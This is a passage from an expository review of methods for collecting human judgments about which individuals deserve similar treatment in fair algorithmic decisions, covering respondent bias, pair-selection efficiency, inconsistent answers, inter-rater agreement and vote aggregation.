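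Nguyen and colleagues tested how showing defendants' race affects people's answers. They took 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with similar criminal histories. Their own statistical model had rated one defendant in each pair low-risk and the other high-risk. They asked 234 people whether the difference in ratings was fair. One group saw only the criminal histories, while three others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. Each group had 56 to 61 people.

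People called the difference fair in 54.0% of answers when they saw only criminal history, 55.9% when they also saw race, 54.2% with sex and 58.5% with age. None of these gaps was statistically significant after Nguyen and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. People mentioned race in 13 of the optional comments, and in 11 of those they called the ratings unfair but dismissed race as a factor. By contrast, they mentioned age in 66 comments and used it to defend the ratings in about 62% of them, often saying that a younger person was more likely to offend again.

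These averages could hide opposite reactions. If some people excused a high rating for a white defendant and others objected to it more strongly, the overall percentage might hardly change. The participants also judged unequal outcomes rather than saying directly whether two people were similar. And Nguyen and colleagues offered a bonus for answers in line with "common sense", which could discourage people from expressing unusual views about race in either direction.

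They conclude that a measure of similarity should include age and sex but ignore race. They base this on legal and moral arguments rather than on the experiment, in which none of the three features made a significant difference. Their main argument against including race concerns two defendants who are identical except that one is black and rated high-risk, and the other is white and rated low-risk. If race adds to the distance between them, the measure might no longer count them as similar, and the obvious unfairness of their ratings would go unnoticed.

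This is a good argument against a formula that treats race as one more difference between people. It is a weaker reason to hide race from respondents, who can see that one defendant is black and the other white and still say the two deserve the same treatment. Showing race is a problem only if respondents treat it as a relevant difference. A researcher can check for that by showing race to a random half of the panel and seeing which edges change.

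Shah's 2026 survey falls in between. Its profiles omitted race, but the task's heading named the population, African-American or Caucasian, to which both defendants belonged. Respondents therefore knew each defendant's race but never compared defendants of different races, so they could not make the kind of correction that Fleisher describes. Shah also treats the make-up of the panel as a separate choice from whose profiles it judges. A follow-up study recruited black respondents to judge black defendants and white respondents to judge white ones, though sharing a defendant's race is very different from having been a defendant.

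### When the respondents are prejudiced

Fleisher objects that a panel can pass its own prejudices into the measure of similarity. A large enough panel will cancel out random mistakes, as when one person rates an applicant too high and the next rates her too low. Researchers often hope for this, but Fleisher argues that human bias is often systematic, with most people erring in the same direction, so that collecting more answers only makes the error look more certain. He cites decades of psychological research on biases that people don't know they have. Some psychologists and philosophers think the subjects of these studies know about their prejudice and hide it, but Fleisher points out that hidden prejudice would distort the answers just as much.

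Suppose that a short record deserves an allowance of 60 points, but loan officers generally distrust immigrants and allow only 20. They see D as a 660, E as a 610 and F as a 560. They judge A similar to B and C similar to D, and no other pair similar. A fair-minded officer drew the same two edges when we hid the short records from her, and a hundred officers with this prejudice would draw them too. The graph has no edge between B and D, so it doesn't rule out treating D worse than B. It does have an edge between C and D, so a bank that gave D a much better chance than C, as she deserves, would appear to be treating similar people differently.

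Fleisher accepts that we can't do without human judgment, and notes that moral philosophers rely on intuitions about cases all the time. But they also test those intuitions against general principles and revise whichever seems less secure, a method known as reflective equilibrium. Using this method with a panel would mean treating its answers as evidence to question, for example by asking the officers why D is like C and whether they would say the same of someone with a long record.

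Fleisher also recommends checking the results against measures of group fairness, which can reveal a bias too small to notice in any single pair. If the bank follows the prejudiced graph and lends only to A and B, it approves two of the three applicants with long records and none of the three with short ones. That gap is a reason to recheck the graph's edges. But unequal rates don't prove that the graph is biased, because a bank that judged everyone correctly and lent to A, B and D would still approve two of three in one group and one of three in the other.

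Fleisher knew of no work on individual fairness that explicitly considered implicit bias, though Lahoti and colleagues had proposed ranking within groups partly to counter widespread bias.

Jung and colleagues trained a system to follow each student's judgments with varying strictness. Stricter enforcement tended to go with a smaller gap between black and white defendants in how often the system wrongly predicted that they would reoffend. The link was weaker for other racial groups. The result is mildly reassuring, but a system that must treat many pairs alike is pushed towards treating everyone alike, which narrows such gaps whoever chose the pairs. To tell whether the students' judgments had helped, one would need to compare the results with those from the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

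None of these studies measured how prejudiced their respondents were. Nguyen and colleagues collected comments, but these were optional and would not reveal a bias that someone conceals or doesn't know about.

### Language models as respondents

Language models could be used in place of a panel to answer thousands of questions about pairs at little cost. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how well the models' answers match people's on a different kind of fairness question. A participant imagines being, for example, one of four pirates who divide ten items of treasure. The participant learns what each item is worth to them and which ones they received, then says whether the share is acceptable or whether they would rather swap with another pirate. Han and colleagues had answers from 150 people to ten questions each, and put the same questions to seven models.

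The models gave the same answer as the corresponding person between 55% and 67% of the time, where guessing at random would give about 50%. Newer and larger models did no better. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent of the seven, matched people 61% of the time, and the small model Phi-4 did best. No model could have scored 100%, because people who saw the same question sometimes disagreed. But even when compared with the most common human answer to each question, the models agreed only 60% to 82% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Terra agreed 68% of the time.

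These percentages may not carry over to similarity judgments, since judging one's own share of treasure differs from judging whether two strangers deserve the same treatment. The pattern of agreement is still a reason for caution, because the models agreed with people most when a share was very large or very small, which is also when people agreed most with each other. A researcher needs a panel mainly for harder cases, such as the pairs that divided the parents and social workers.

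Han and colleagues also trained two of the models on the human answers. The models mostly learned to give the most common answer and did not reproduce the range of views. If such a model had replaced the 12 people in the child welfare study, its answers would have shown a clear preference for one child in the pair on which the people split five to six.

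## Choosing which pairs to ask about

A language model could judge every pair in a dataset, but people get tired. A group of n individuals contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The loan officer easily judged all 15 pairs among six applicants. With 600 applicants she would face 179,700 pairs, and with 1,200 about four times as many. Researchers can usually ask about only a small share of the pairs, and which ones they choose makes a large difference.

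### Sorting 600 people into five classes

Suppose 600 applicants fall into five equivalence classes of 120, and a respondent can always tell whether two applicants belong to the same class. This is a best case, because nobody is this reliable and similarity judgments often aren't transitive.

Asking about every pair would waste most of the questions. If applicants 1 and 2 belong to the same class, and so do 2 and 3, then so do 1 and 3. The researcher only needs enough yes answers to link all 120 members of each class, directly or through other members.

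We can estimate roughly how many random pairs that takes from a standard result about random graphs. If we add edges at random among m people, the group tends to become fully linked at around (m/2) × ln m edges, where ln is the natural logarithm. With fewer edges, some people will probably have none. For m = 120 this gives 60 × 4.79, or about 287 edges, so the five classes need about 1,436 in total. But only a yes adds an edge, and only 119 of an applicant's 599 possible partners are in the same class. About one random pair in five therefore gets a yes, so it takes about 7,200 questions to collect 1,436 yeses.

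Even 7,200 random pairs is a bare minimum. With that many, the average applicant appears in 24 pairs, but each class still contains, on average, about one applicant who has never been paired with a classmate. It takes about 9,900 random pairs to have a 50% chance of linking everyone within each of the five classes, and about 13,600 to have a 95% chance.

A researcher needs far fewer questions if she chooses each one based on the earlier answers. She keeps one representative of each class and compares every newcomer with the representatives, one at a time, until the respondent says yes. If she knows there are only five classes, four noes put the newcomer in the fifth. No newcomer needs more than four questions, so the total can't exceed 2,390. If she always tries the representatives in the same order, the total is about 1,700, because newcomers from the first class need only one question each.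 If she doesn't know the number of classes, four noes might also mean that the newcomer belongs to a sixth, and the maximum rises to 2,985.

Questions about pairs can't do much better than this. *Query Complexity of Clustering with Side Information* (2017) explains that even with error-free answers, the number of questions has to grow in proportion to the number of people times the number of classes, unless the researcher has other information about who belongs together. *Clustering Via Crowdsourcing* (2016) extends this to classes of nearly equal size, like the five here. Intuitively, this is because a "no" rules out only one class. Mistaken answers increase the number of questions needed, and according to *Clustering with Noisy Queries* (2017), the number rises as answers about people in the same class get harder to tell from answers about people in different classes.

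Sorting into piles avoids this limit because the respondent chooses among all five piles at once. The researcher gets all 35,700 edges within the classes from 600 placements. Each placement may well take longer than a yes-or-no answer, though, since the respondent has to keep five piles in mind.

### From questions to hours

Respondents in the survey by Wang and colleagues spent about 21 seconds on each defendant. If every question about the 600 applicants took that long, the methods would compare like this:

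| Method | Questions | Hours for one respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 179,700 | 1,063 |
| Random pairs, 95% chance of linking every class | 13,600 | 80 |
| Random pairs, bare minimum | 7,200 | 43 |
| Newcomers against representatives | At most 2,390 | 14 |
| Sorting into piles | 600 | 3.6 |

Ratings save time in the same way as piles. Each respondent's 200 ratings covered 19,900 pairs. Asking about those pairs one at a time would take about 118 hours at the same pace, or three working weeks.

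These hours are rough estimates, because the 21 seconds covered three questions about one defendant, whereas a question about a pair needs one answer but requires reading two profiles. Researchers can also divide the work among several people if they are willing to treat the panel's judgments as interchangeable.

Lahoti and colleagues avoided the problem in their simulated admissions example by having a statistical model answer. They drew 5,538 random pairs (N log₂ N) for 600 applicants. A person would need about 33 hours to judge that many, and with five equal classes about 14 applicants would still have no edge. The system they trained worked with far fewer pairs, so a fully linked graph is not always necessary.

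### What 50 random pairs reach

Coverage is the share of individuals, pairs and group combinations that the collected judgments include. It was very low in the student study by Jung and colleagues, which showed each student 50 random pairs from 5,829 COMPAS records. Fifty pairs include at most 100 defendants, or 1.7% of the total, and are about one in 340,000 of the possible pairs. The 43 students together supplied 1,432 constraints. Even if no defendant appeared in more than one constraint, these would include only 2,864 defendants and leave more than half without an edge.

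Random draws also cover combinations of groups poorly. The records list five races and two sexes, which makes ten groups and 55 kinds of pair, counting pairs within a group. A student who answers 50 questions must miss at least five kinds, and a random draw misses many more because most defendants belong to a few large groups.

When a student judges 50 random pairs, fewer than one defendant on average appears twice. The researcher therefore almost never gets the same student's judgments on all three pairs among defendants A, B and C, and can't tell whether those judgments are transitive. The same 50 questions would cover all 45 pairs among ten defendants, with five left over for repeats. Using only ten defendants would be better for studying how one person judges, but poor for training a system that has to handle thousands of different cases.

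Choosing questions well can't make up for asking very few, because a person who never comes up in a question could belong to any class. *Learning to Cluster via Same-Cluster Queries* (2021) presents methods for when the number of classes is unknown, and notes that with far fewer questions than people, it is in general impossible to place everyone correctly.

### Pairs within groups and across them

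If the loan officer never compares people from different groups, the bank can satisfy every edge in the graph and still lend to everyone in one group and nobody in the other, as with the six applicants earlier. Asking about more pairs within the groups doesn't help. If s(x) is person x's score, an edge between x and y requires |s(x) − s(y)| to stay within the tolerance. Adding the same number c to the score of everyone in one group leaves every difference within that group unchanged, so answers about pairs within groups can't limit c, which determines how one group fares against the other.

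Answers about pairs from different groups do narrow down the allowance. Suppose the researcher knows that the officer finds two people alike if they are up to 20 points apart after she adds the same allowance, c, to every short record's score. Her yes to B and D, at 720 and 640, means that c is between 60 and 100. Her yes to C and E, at 650 and 590, means that it is between 40 and 80. Her no to A and D, at 740 and 640, rules out 80 to 120. Together, the three answers show that c is at least 60 and less than 80. The officer's actual allowance is 60.

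Edges between groups also limit score differences within each group. If A and B belong to one group and each has an edge to D in another, their scores can differ by at most twice the tolerance, even if nobody compared A with B. Edges within groups place no such limit on differences between groups, so a researcher who can ask about only one kind of pair should usually choose cross-group pairs.

When one group is small, random sampling yields few pairs that include its members. Suppose 60 of the 600 applicants are immigrants and the other 540 have long records. Then about 81% of all pairs join two people with long records, 18% join people from different groups, and 1% join two immigrants. In a random sample of 500 pairs, we would expect about 405, 90 and 5 of these, respectively.

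With stratified sampling, the researcher sets these numbers in advance, for example 150 pairs of people with long records, 250 cross-group pairs and 100 pairs of immigrants. The sample then no longer resembles the population, so to estimate how often the officer says yes across all pairs, the researcher has to weight each kind of pair by its true share.

Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) used a stratified design in one part of *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*. They showed people pairs of online comments that were meant to differ only in the group mentioned, and asked whether a moderator could fairly delete one but not the other. They chose 240 pairs each for gender, race and religion, so no category's result depended on only a few pairs. Each pair was shown to nine people. Respondents called different treatment unfair in 83.5% of answers about gender,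 82.4% about race and 88.4% about religion.

Cross-group questions are often the hardest to answer. The rank matching that Lahoti and colleagues propose avoids them, but it sets c without asking anyone about it. Even a few dozen cross-group answers would show whether respondents agree with the result.

### Saving questions with transitivity

Database researchers face a similar problem when they merge two shops' catalogues and need people to say which entries describe the same product. Wang, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Transitive Relations for Crowdsourced Joins*, saved questions with two rules:

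- If x matches y, and y matches z, then x matches z.
- If x matches y, and y does not match z, then x does not match z.

If two products both differ from a third, they may or may not match each other, so two "no" answers don't settle the remaining pair. The order of the questions therefore matters. Suppose x and y match and z matches neither. If we ask about x and y first, and then about y and z, we can infer that x and z don't match. If we ask about the two non-matching pairs first, we still have to ask about x and y. Wang, Li and colleagues had a program estimate how likely each pair was to match, and asked about the most likely pairs first.

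They tried this on 997 records of research papers, which make 496,506 pairs. The program discarded the unlikely matches, leaving 29,281. With error-free answers, the two rules reduced the number of questions to 1,237, and the best possible order would have needed 1,065. Much of the reduction came from large classes. One paper had 102 records, which make 5,151 pairs but need only 101 yes answers. For two product catalogues with few matching entries, even the best order only reduced the number of questions from 8,315 to 6,134.

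With real workers answering 20 questions per task, the rules cut the number of tasks for the research papers from 1,465 to 52 and the time from 755 hours to 32. Accuracy, measured by combining how many matches the workers found and how many of those were correct, fell from 79.8% to 74.3% because a single wrong answer can lead to further wrong conclusions. For the products, the number of tasks fell only from 158 to 144, and the time rose from 22 hours to 30 because some questions had to wait for earlier answers.

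Matching catalogue entries is transitive because two entries either describe the same product or they don't. The loan officer's judgments aren't transitive, since she finds A like B and B like D, but not A like D. If we ask about A–B and B–D, the first rule adds an edge between A and D that she would reject. If we ask about A–D and B–D, we wrongly infer from the second rule that A and B are not alike. If we ask about A–B and A–D, the second rule removes the edge between B and D, one of only two that connect the groups. Each time, we skip one question and infer the wrong answer to it, and the order of the questions determines which answer we get wrong. The rules are therefore safe only when respondents have clear classes in mind, such as five levels of risk.

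The program that discards unlikely pairs is more dangerous. *Query Complexity of Clustering with Side Information* shows that information from the data can drastically reduce the number of questions, but in fairness work that information may be what respondents are supposed to correct. Suppose the program skips any two applicants whose credit scores differ by more than 50 points. Only A–B, C–D, D–E and E–F remain, and the officer says yes only to A–B. She never sees B–D or C–E, whose scores differ by 80 and 60 points. The filter has removed both edges between the groups, so the resulting graph would suggest that no immigrant deserves the same treatment as anyone with a long record.

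### Ordering people by comparison

Some adaptive methods don't need classes. Ilvento's scheme needs roughly N log₂ N triplet questions, or 5,500 for 600 people, to order them by their distance from one representative. The researcher then asks for the actual distances of the first and last person. If the two differ by no more than a chosen margin, the researcher gives everyone in between the same value. Otherwise, the researcher splits the line in half and repeats the step on each half. A margin of 0.1 would require dozens of these numerical answers, compared with 179,700 to get every distance directly.

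However, one representative reveals little about some pairs. Two people who are both 0.3 away from her could be identical or up to 0.6 apart. Ilvento therefore combines several representatives and shows that choosing them at random works well if most people have many others close to them. Members of a small, unusual group may have few people close to them. If we draw ten representatives at random from the 600 applicants, the chance that none of them is an immigrant is about one in three. Choosing some representatives from each group avoids this.

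A similar idea can reduce the number of cross-group questions. Suppose the 540 applicants with long records already have a ranking that the loan officer accepts. To place an immigrant in it, we ask whether she deserves treatment at least as good as the applicant in the middle. If the answer is yes, we ask the same question about the middle applicant in the upper half, and if it is no, in the lower half. We keep halving the ranking this way until we find her place, which takes at most ten questions. The 60 immigrants therefore need no more than 600 questions, although there are 32,400 cross-group pairs. Unlike matching by rank, this method doesn't assume that the two groups are equally deserving. But it depends heavily on the first few answers, because a mistake there leads us to search the wrong half.

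### Asking where a model is least sure

In active learning, a model trained on the answers so far picks the next questions. Dorner and colleagues used this method in the main part of their study. They created a pool of 100,000 pairs by rewriting comments about one group to mention another. They did this in three ways: swapping words from lists, using a model trained to rewrite text, and using the language model GPT-3. In some pairs, the two comments did not deserve equal treatment. For example, calling a film "so old" is harmless, but calling it "so gay" is an insult.

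They paid $0.83 for 11 questions, one of which was an attention check with an obvious answer, so each useful answer cost about eight cents. One answer for every pair in the pool would have cost about $8,300. According to a website used by such workers, their pay averaged $16.17 an hour, which would mean about 17 seconds per question. The 21 seconds assumed above therefore seems a reasonable guess for pairs too, at least when the profiles are short.

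Respondents chose among four options much like those Jung and colleagues proposed, but they were asked what the average American would say. Dorner and colleagues reduced the answers to whether the two comments should get similar treatment and trained a language model to predict this for new pairs.

To choose the next questions, they gave each remaining pair the score

1 − (probability of the answer the model thinks more likely)

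A pair that the model gives a 95% probability of deserving similar treatment scores 0.05, and a pair at 50% scores 0.5. In each of six rounds, the researchers asked about the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs, then trained the model on the new answers. After discarding failed responses, they had 5,490 answers, covering about 5.5% of the pool.

They normally asked only one person about each pair, because asking three people about a third as many pairs was generally no better in simulations. But they got two more opinions on each of 500 pairs that the respondent had labelled similar and the model had also labelled similar, but with low confidence. The majority went against the first answer for 47% of these pairs. With the extra opinions, the model identified 28.6% of the pairs that people thought did not need similar treatment, up from 15.1% without them. Second opinions can therefore be worth getting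 if the researcher knows which pairs to seek them for.

To test the model, Dorner and colleagues drew 500 pairs at random and asked five people about each. The majority wanted similar treatment for 78.8% of the pairs. After nearly 5,500 answers, the model at its best setting recognised 86.8% of these pairs but fewer than half (46.6%) of the rest. The average of the two rates is 66.7%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

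It is also unclear how much the choice of questions helped. In simulations with artificial rules and 30% wrong answers, choosing uncertain pairs raised the average score from about 75% to 79% on one rule and 80% on the other. Only the second gain was clearly larger than the margin of error. The study did not make the same comparison with human answers, which would have required training a second model on 5,490 answers about random pairs.

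The variety of the pairs seems to have mattered more than the answers. Dorner and colleagues trained systems for detecting toxic comments to treat both comments in a pair alike. A system trained on pairs made by swapping 50 common terms, such as names of religions, gave both comments the same verdict in 98.3% of new pairs of that kind, but in only 86.3% of pairs from the rewriting model. A system trained on the rewriting model's pairs did so in about 95% of both kinds. Using the human answers to remove bad pairs from the pool made no clear difference, because there were few to remove. Among pairs that people had judged similar, the share with matching verdicts went from 96.5% to 97.4%, which is within the margin of error. A pool of random loan applicants would contain far more pairs that don't deserve an edge, so human answers would matter more.

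Active learning doesn't select pairs that the model classifies confidently but wrongly. If the model has learned from credit scores that people 80 points apart are never alike, it will give B and D a low similarity score, and the loan officer will never see them. The answers collected are also unrepresentative, because they concern unusually difficult pairs. Setting aside part of the budget for cross-group pairs drawn at random would help with both problems. In a budget of 1,000 questions, 200 such pairs would preserve most of the savings from adaptive selection and give the officer a chance to correct the model's confident errors.

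## Handling contradictions and disagreement

Some answers will conflict, however carefully a researcher chooses the pairs. Suppose the loan officer says on Monday that B and D are alike, and on Thursday that they aren't. We then have to decide which answer to use. Now suppose she gives the same answers every time, but says that A is like B and B is like D, while A is not like D. Her answers don't sort the applicants into groups of equals. A second officer may also disagree with her about B and D, and asking either of them again won't settle that.

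Random slips and considered disagreements look much the same in a spreadsheet of yes-or-no answers, but they need different remedies. It makes sense to average away the slips, but not the disagreements.

### When one person changes an answer

Some of the best evidence on changed answers comes from a different moral question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and 404 people completed at least three of the five sessions, which took up to two weeks. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. To keep people from recognising them, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left.

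People departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, and much less consistent when the features were evenly split. Someone who departs from her usual answer at random 20% of the time will give different answers 32% of the time when asked the same question twice (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), compared with 11% for someone who departs 6% of the time. These rates may not carry over to similarity judgments, but people also have to decide close cases when they answer yes or no about two applicants who are borderline similar.

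If the changes are random slips, repeating the question helps. A respondent who is wrong 20% of the time will be wrong about 10% of the time if we ask her three times and keep the more common answer. But that triples the work, and not every change is a slip. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while reasoning about it. Two of them did so when asked why a patient's dependents should or shouldn't count. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) questioned people about allocating kidneys in ten separate sessions and trained models on the answers from different sessions. The models' predictions differed significantly, which suggests that some people had changed how they decided.

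Keswani and colleagues found that many of their steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have been getting tired, in which case their early answers are better, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case we should use the later ones. We can't tell which from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well. For a fairness graph, a researcher could repeat a few pairs, show the respondent any two answers that differ, and ask her which one she stands by and why.

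Asking each person ten repeated pairs is enough to estimate how consistent a panel of 20 is overall, but not how consistent each member is. Someone who changes her answer on 20% of repeated pairs has an 11% chance of changing none of the ten answers and a 12% chance of changing four or more.

### When two yeses and a no make sense

Shah counts two people as similar when the distance between them is at most 1. Suppose three people stand on a line at 0, 0.8 and 1.6. Neighbours are 0.8 apart, so they are similar, but the two people at the ends are 1.6 apart, so they are not. A respondent who says yes to both neighbouring pairs and no to the end pair has applied the rule correctly.

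Economists faced the same problem with indifference. They generally assumed that it is transitive, which would sort everything a person might choose into equivalence classes. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) examines what happens without that assumption. Its example is a row of 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube of sugar and the last five, with each cup containing a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but a person who likes one cube will not be indifferent between the first cup and the last. A semiorder ranks two items only if they differ by more than a fixed margin, and otherwise treats them as tied. The loan officer's judgments fit this description, with a margin of 20 points.

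Besides small differences, another cause is that a respondent may accept more than one reason for similar treatment. For example, she might think that two defendants deserve the same treatment if they match on either the charge or the criminal record. If X and Y face the same charge, and Y and Z have the same record, she will say yes to both pairs, but X and Z may have nothing in common.

So three answers about three people can't prove that such a respondent made a mistake, but answers about four people can if she is judging a single quantity with a fixed margin. Suppose the officer finds one applicant similar to three others, but finds no two of those three similar to each other. All three must be within 20 points of the first applicant, so they span at most 40 points. But they must also be more than 20 points from each other, which means they span more than 40. Since both can't be true,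 the officer either made a mistake or is considering more than one quantity.

Directional answers should be more consistent with each other than "alike" answers. If an officer says that B must do at least as well as D, D at least as well as F, and F at least as well as B, the bank can satisfy her only by treating all three the same. She could have chosen "alike" and didn't, so she probably made a mistake.

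Jung and colleagues accept any set of answers, consistent or not. But the exact version of their constraints still imposes transitivity. If h(A) = h(B) and h(B) = h(D), then h(A) = h(D), even though the officer never asked for A and D to be treated alike.

### Forcing the answers into groups

If respondents do have classes in mind, then two yeses and a no among three people must include a mistake. Repairing the graph by adding edges until everyone who is linked through others is also linked directly can badly distort it.

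With the 600 applicants in five classes of 120, one false yes between two classes links everyone in the first to everyone in the second. This creates 120 × 120 = 14,400 false edges, counting the original mistake. There were only 14,280 correct edges within the two classes, so more than half of the edges in the merged class are wrong. Expecting only one mistake is also unrealistic. Of the 7,200 random pairs discussed earlier, about 5,770 join people from different classes. If the respondent wrongly says yes to just 1% of those, she creates about 58 false links, easily enough to merge all five classes.

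Correlation clustering, a more careful repair, looks for the grouping that contradicts the fewest answers. A contradiction is a yes for two people in different groups or a no for two people in the same group. Three applicants can be grouped in five ways. The middle column below shows the number of contradictions for each grouping if the officer says yes to A–B, yes to B–D and no to A–D. The last column shows the number for ten officers, of whom nine say yes to A–B, six to B–D and two to A–D.

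| Grouping | Answers contradicted, one officer | Answers contradicted, ten officers |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D together | 1 | 13 |
| A and B together, D alone | 1 | 9 |
| B and D together, A alone | 1 | 15 |
| A and D together, B alone | 3 | 23 |
| Everyone alone | 2 | 17 |

With one officer, three groupings tie, so we can't tell which of her answers is wrong. With ten officers, the best grouping puts A and B in one group and D in another, and it contradicts nine of the 30 answers.

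This grouping also removes the edge between B and D, which six of the ten officers wanted and which is the only link between the two groups of applicants in the example. If the officers were judging by a margin instead of by classes, their answers needed no correction, and the program removed a valid edge. Correlation clustering is therefore suitable only when there is reason to believe that respondents think in classes.

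Finding the closest acceptable graph also becomes difficult with many people. Ten people can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and the number grows so fast that a program can't try every grouping of 600. Endriss and Grandi (2016) note in *Graph Aggregation* that rules that look for such a graph are typically intractable, so in practice researchers have to accept an approximate answer.

The method needs "no" answers as well as "yes" answers. In a random sample of 7,200 pairs, about 577 link any two particular classes. If the respondent wrongly answers yes to one of them, merging the classes contradicts 576 "no" answers, while keeping them apart contradicts only one "yes". If the researcher had instead asked mostly about likely matches and collected no other answers between those two classes, merging them would contradict nothing, and the method would wrongly merge them.

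### Contradictions that a sparse sample hides

To check whether a respondent's answers are consistent, we need triangles, meaning sets of three people for which she has judged all three pairs. Random samples of pairs contain few triangles. Among 600 people there are about 35.8 million possible triangles. If we draw 600 pairs at random, each pair has about a 1 in 300 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes all three pairs of a given triangle is about 1 in 27 million. We should therefore expect about one triangle.

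The 5,538 pairs that Lahoti and colleagues drew for their simulated applicants should contain about 1,050 groups of three in which every pair was compared. None of these groups could have revealed a contradiction. The answers came from a model that called two applicants similar when their predicted chances of success fell in the same quantile, so they were transitive by construction. People's answers won't be, so this kind of experiment doesn't show how well a method handles contradictions.

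A mistake can go undetected even in a complete triangle. With five equal classes, about 48% of triangles contain people from three different classes, in which case the right answer for every pair is no. If the respondent wrongly says yes to one pair, the one yes and two noes are still consistent with each other.

Researchers therefore have to build consistency checks into the questions. One simple way is to wait until a respondent has said yes to two pairs that share a person, and then ask about the third pair. This takes one extra question and tests only triangles in which a no would be informative. If she says no, the researcher can repeat the question later in the session. If she is sorting people into classes and answers wrongly one time in ten, she will repeat a mistaken no only one time in ten. If she said no because the two people really are too far apart for her, she will say no again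 nearly every time.

Measuring disagreement between respondents requires them to judge some of the same pairs. The 43 students in the study by Jung and colleagues had almost no such overlap. If each student got a fresh draw of 50 pairs, the chance that two given students had any pair in common was about one in eight. Such a study can show that students' answers have different consequences, but not whether the students would agree about a particular pair of defendants.

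### Measuring agreement

When several people do judge the same pairs, the simplest measure is how often two of them give the same answer. But two people who say no to nearly everything will agree most of the time without thinking. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer about a randomly chosen pair. Pₑ is the chance that they would agree if everyone answered at random with the same overall shares of yes and no. Kappa is 1 if everybody always agrees and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

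Suppose four loan officers all judge the same four pairs of applicants. There are six ways to choose two of the officers, so there are six chances for two officers to agree about each pair of applicants.

| Pair of applicants | Yes | No | Agreements out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| B–D | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C–D | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A–F | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The officers agree 18 times out of 24, so P is 0.75. Half of the 16 answers are yes, so Pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If only 10% of the answers were yes, Pₑ would be 0.82, and the officers would have to agree 91% of the time to reach the same kappa.

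Shah collected answers that allow this calculation for real similarity judgments. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants from the COMPAS data. They saw each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal history, and answered the question "Should a risk assessment system treat these two defendants similarly?" Kappa was 0.549 and 0.512 for the two populations. If about half of the answers were yes, two annotators would have agreed on roughly three pairs out of four. (Panels who judged which score gaps are acceptable agreed less, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.43.)

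This is well above chance, but it still leaves a lot of disagreement. Some of it may come from the instructions, which defined two defendants as similarly situated if "significantly different" risk scores would be unfair to them. Annotators had to decide for themselves how large a difference was significant. Some of it may also come from annotators who would have answered differently a day later. Shah's account of the survey mentions neither repeated pairs nor planted triangles, so we can't separate these causes.

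Kappa can't separate mistakes from real disagreement. A panel of ten people who all hold the same view, under which half of the pairs are alike, but who each answer wrongly by mistake 10% of the time, would have a kappa of 0.64. A panel of five strict and five lenient people who never make mistakes would have a kappa of 0.63 if they all said yes to a third of the pairs, all said no to another third, and split five to five on the rest. Repeating pairs would distinguish the panels, because members of the first would change their answers on 18% of the repeated pairs, while members of the second would never change theirs.

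### Taking a vote

Lahoti and colleagues describe similarity judgments as subjective and noisy, and suggest combining many people's answers to reduce the problem. The simplest way is to draw an edge between two individuals when enough respondents say they deserve similar treatment. To see how many should be enough, suppose ten respondents share one view and each independently gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

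| Rule for drawing an edge | Share of similar pairs that get an edge | Share of other pairs that get an edge |
|---|---|---|
| All ten say yes | 35% | Almost none |
| At least six say yes | 99.8% | 0.01% |
| At least one says yes | Almost all | 65% |

A majority vote removes independent mistakes very well. It doesn't help with a prejudice that most of the panel shares, as Fleisher warned, and it works badly when some members are strict and others lenient. Shah combined the annotators' answers by majority vote and counted ties as "not similar". If a panel were split evenly between a strict camp and a lenient one, that rule would produce exactly the strict camp's graph, and the graph would not record that half of the respondents had wanted more edges. An odd number of respondents would avoid ties, but the larger camp would then decide every pair on which the two disagreed.

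Voting can also break transitivity when every respondent is consistent. Suppose three officers sort applicants A, B and C into piles:

- The first puts A and B together and leaves C alone.
- The second puts B and C together and leaves A alone.
- The third puts all three together.

The first and third officers want an edge between A and B, the second and third want one between B and C, and only the third wants one between A and C. The majority graph therefore links A to B and B to C but not A to C, so it isn't a set of piles, although all three officers made piles. Endriss and Grandi discuss the best-known problem of this kind, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Majorities can prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x even when every voter's preferences are consistent.

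Changing how the votes on each pair are counted will not fix this. Endriss and Grandi give a short proof of a theorem that Fishburn and Rubinstein published in 1986. The theorem concerns rules that always combine respondents' equivalence classes into equivalence classes for the whole panel. Suppose such a rule decides each pair only from the answers about that pair, accepts every edge that all respondents want, and rejects every edge that none of them want. If there are three or more people to sort, the rule must give each member of some fixed set of respondents a veto, so that an edge appears exactly when everyone in that set says yes.

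If we also want to treat respondents equally, everyone must have a veto. This leaves A, B and C with no edges in the example, and loses about two thirds of the correct edges in the table above. If the rule must return at least one edge whenever every respondent drew at least one, a single respondent must decide the whole graph.

Two methods keep the classes. Correlation clustering uses all the pairs together, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but here it gives no clear answer because each officer's own grouping contradicts four of the nine answers and no other grouping contradicts fewer. Endriss and Grandi also describe choosing the one respondent whose graph is closest to the majority's. This is quick and guarantees that at least one respondent agrees with the graph, but in this example all three officers' graphs are equally close.

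For most fairness graphs, it is better to give up transitivity, because individual fairness works just as well on pairs that don't form classes. The majority graph, which links A to B and B to C but not A to C, has the same shape as the loan officer's judgments about A, B and D, which made sense.

### Weights and separate graphs

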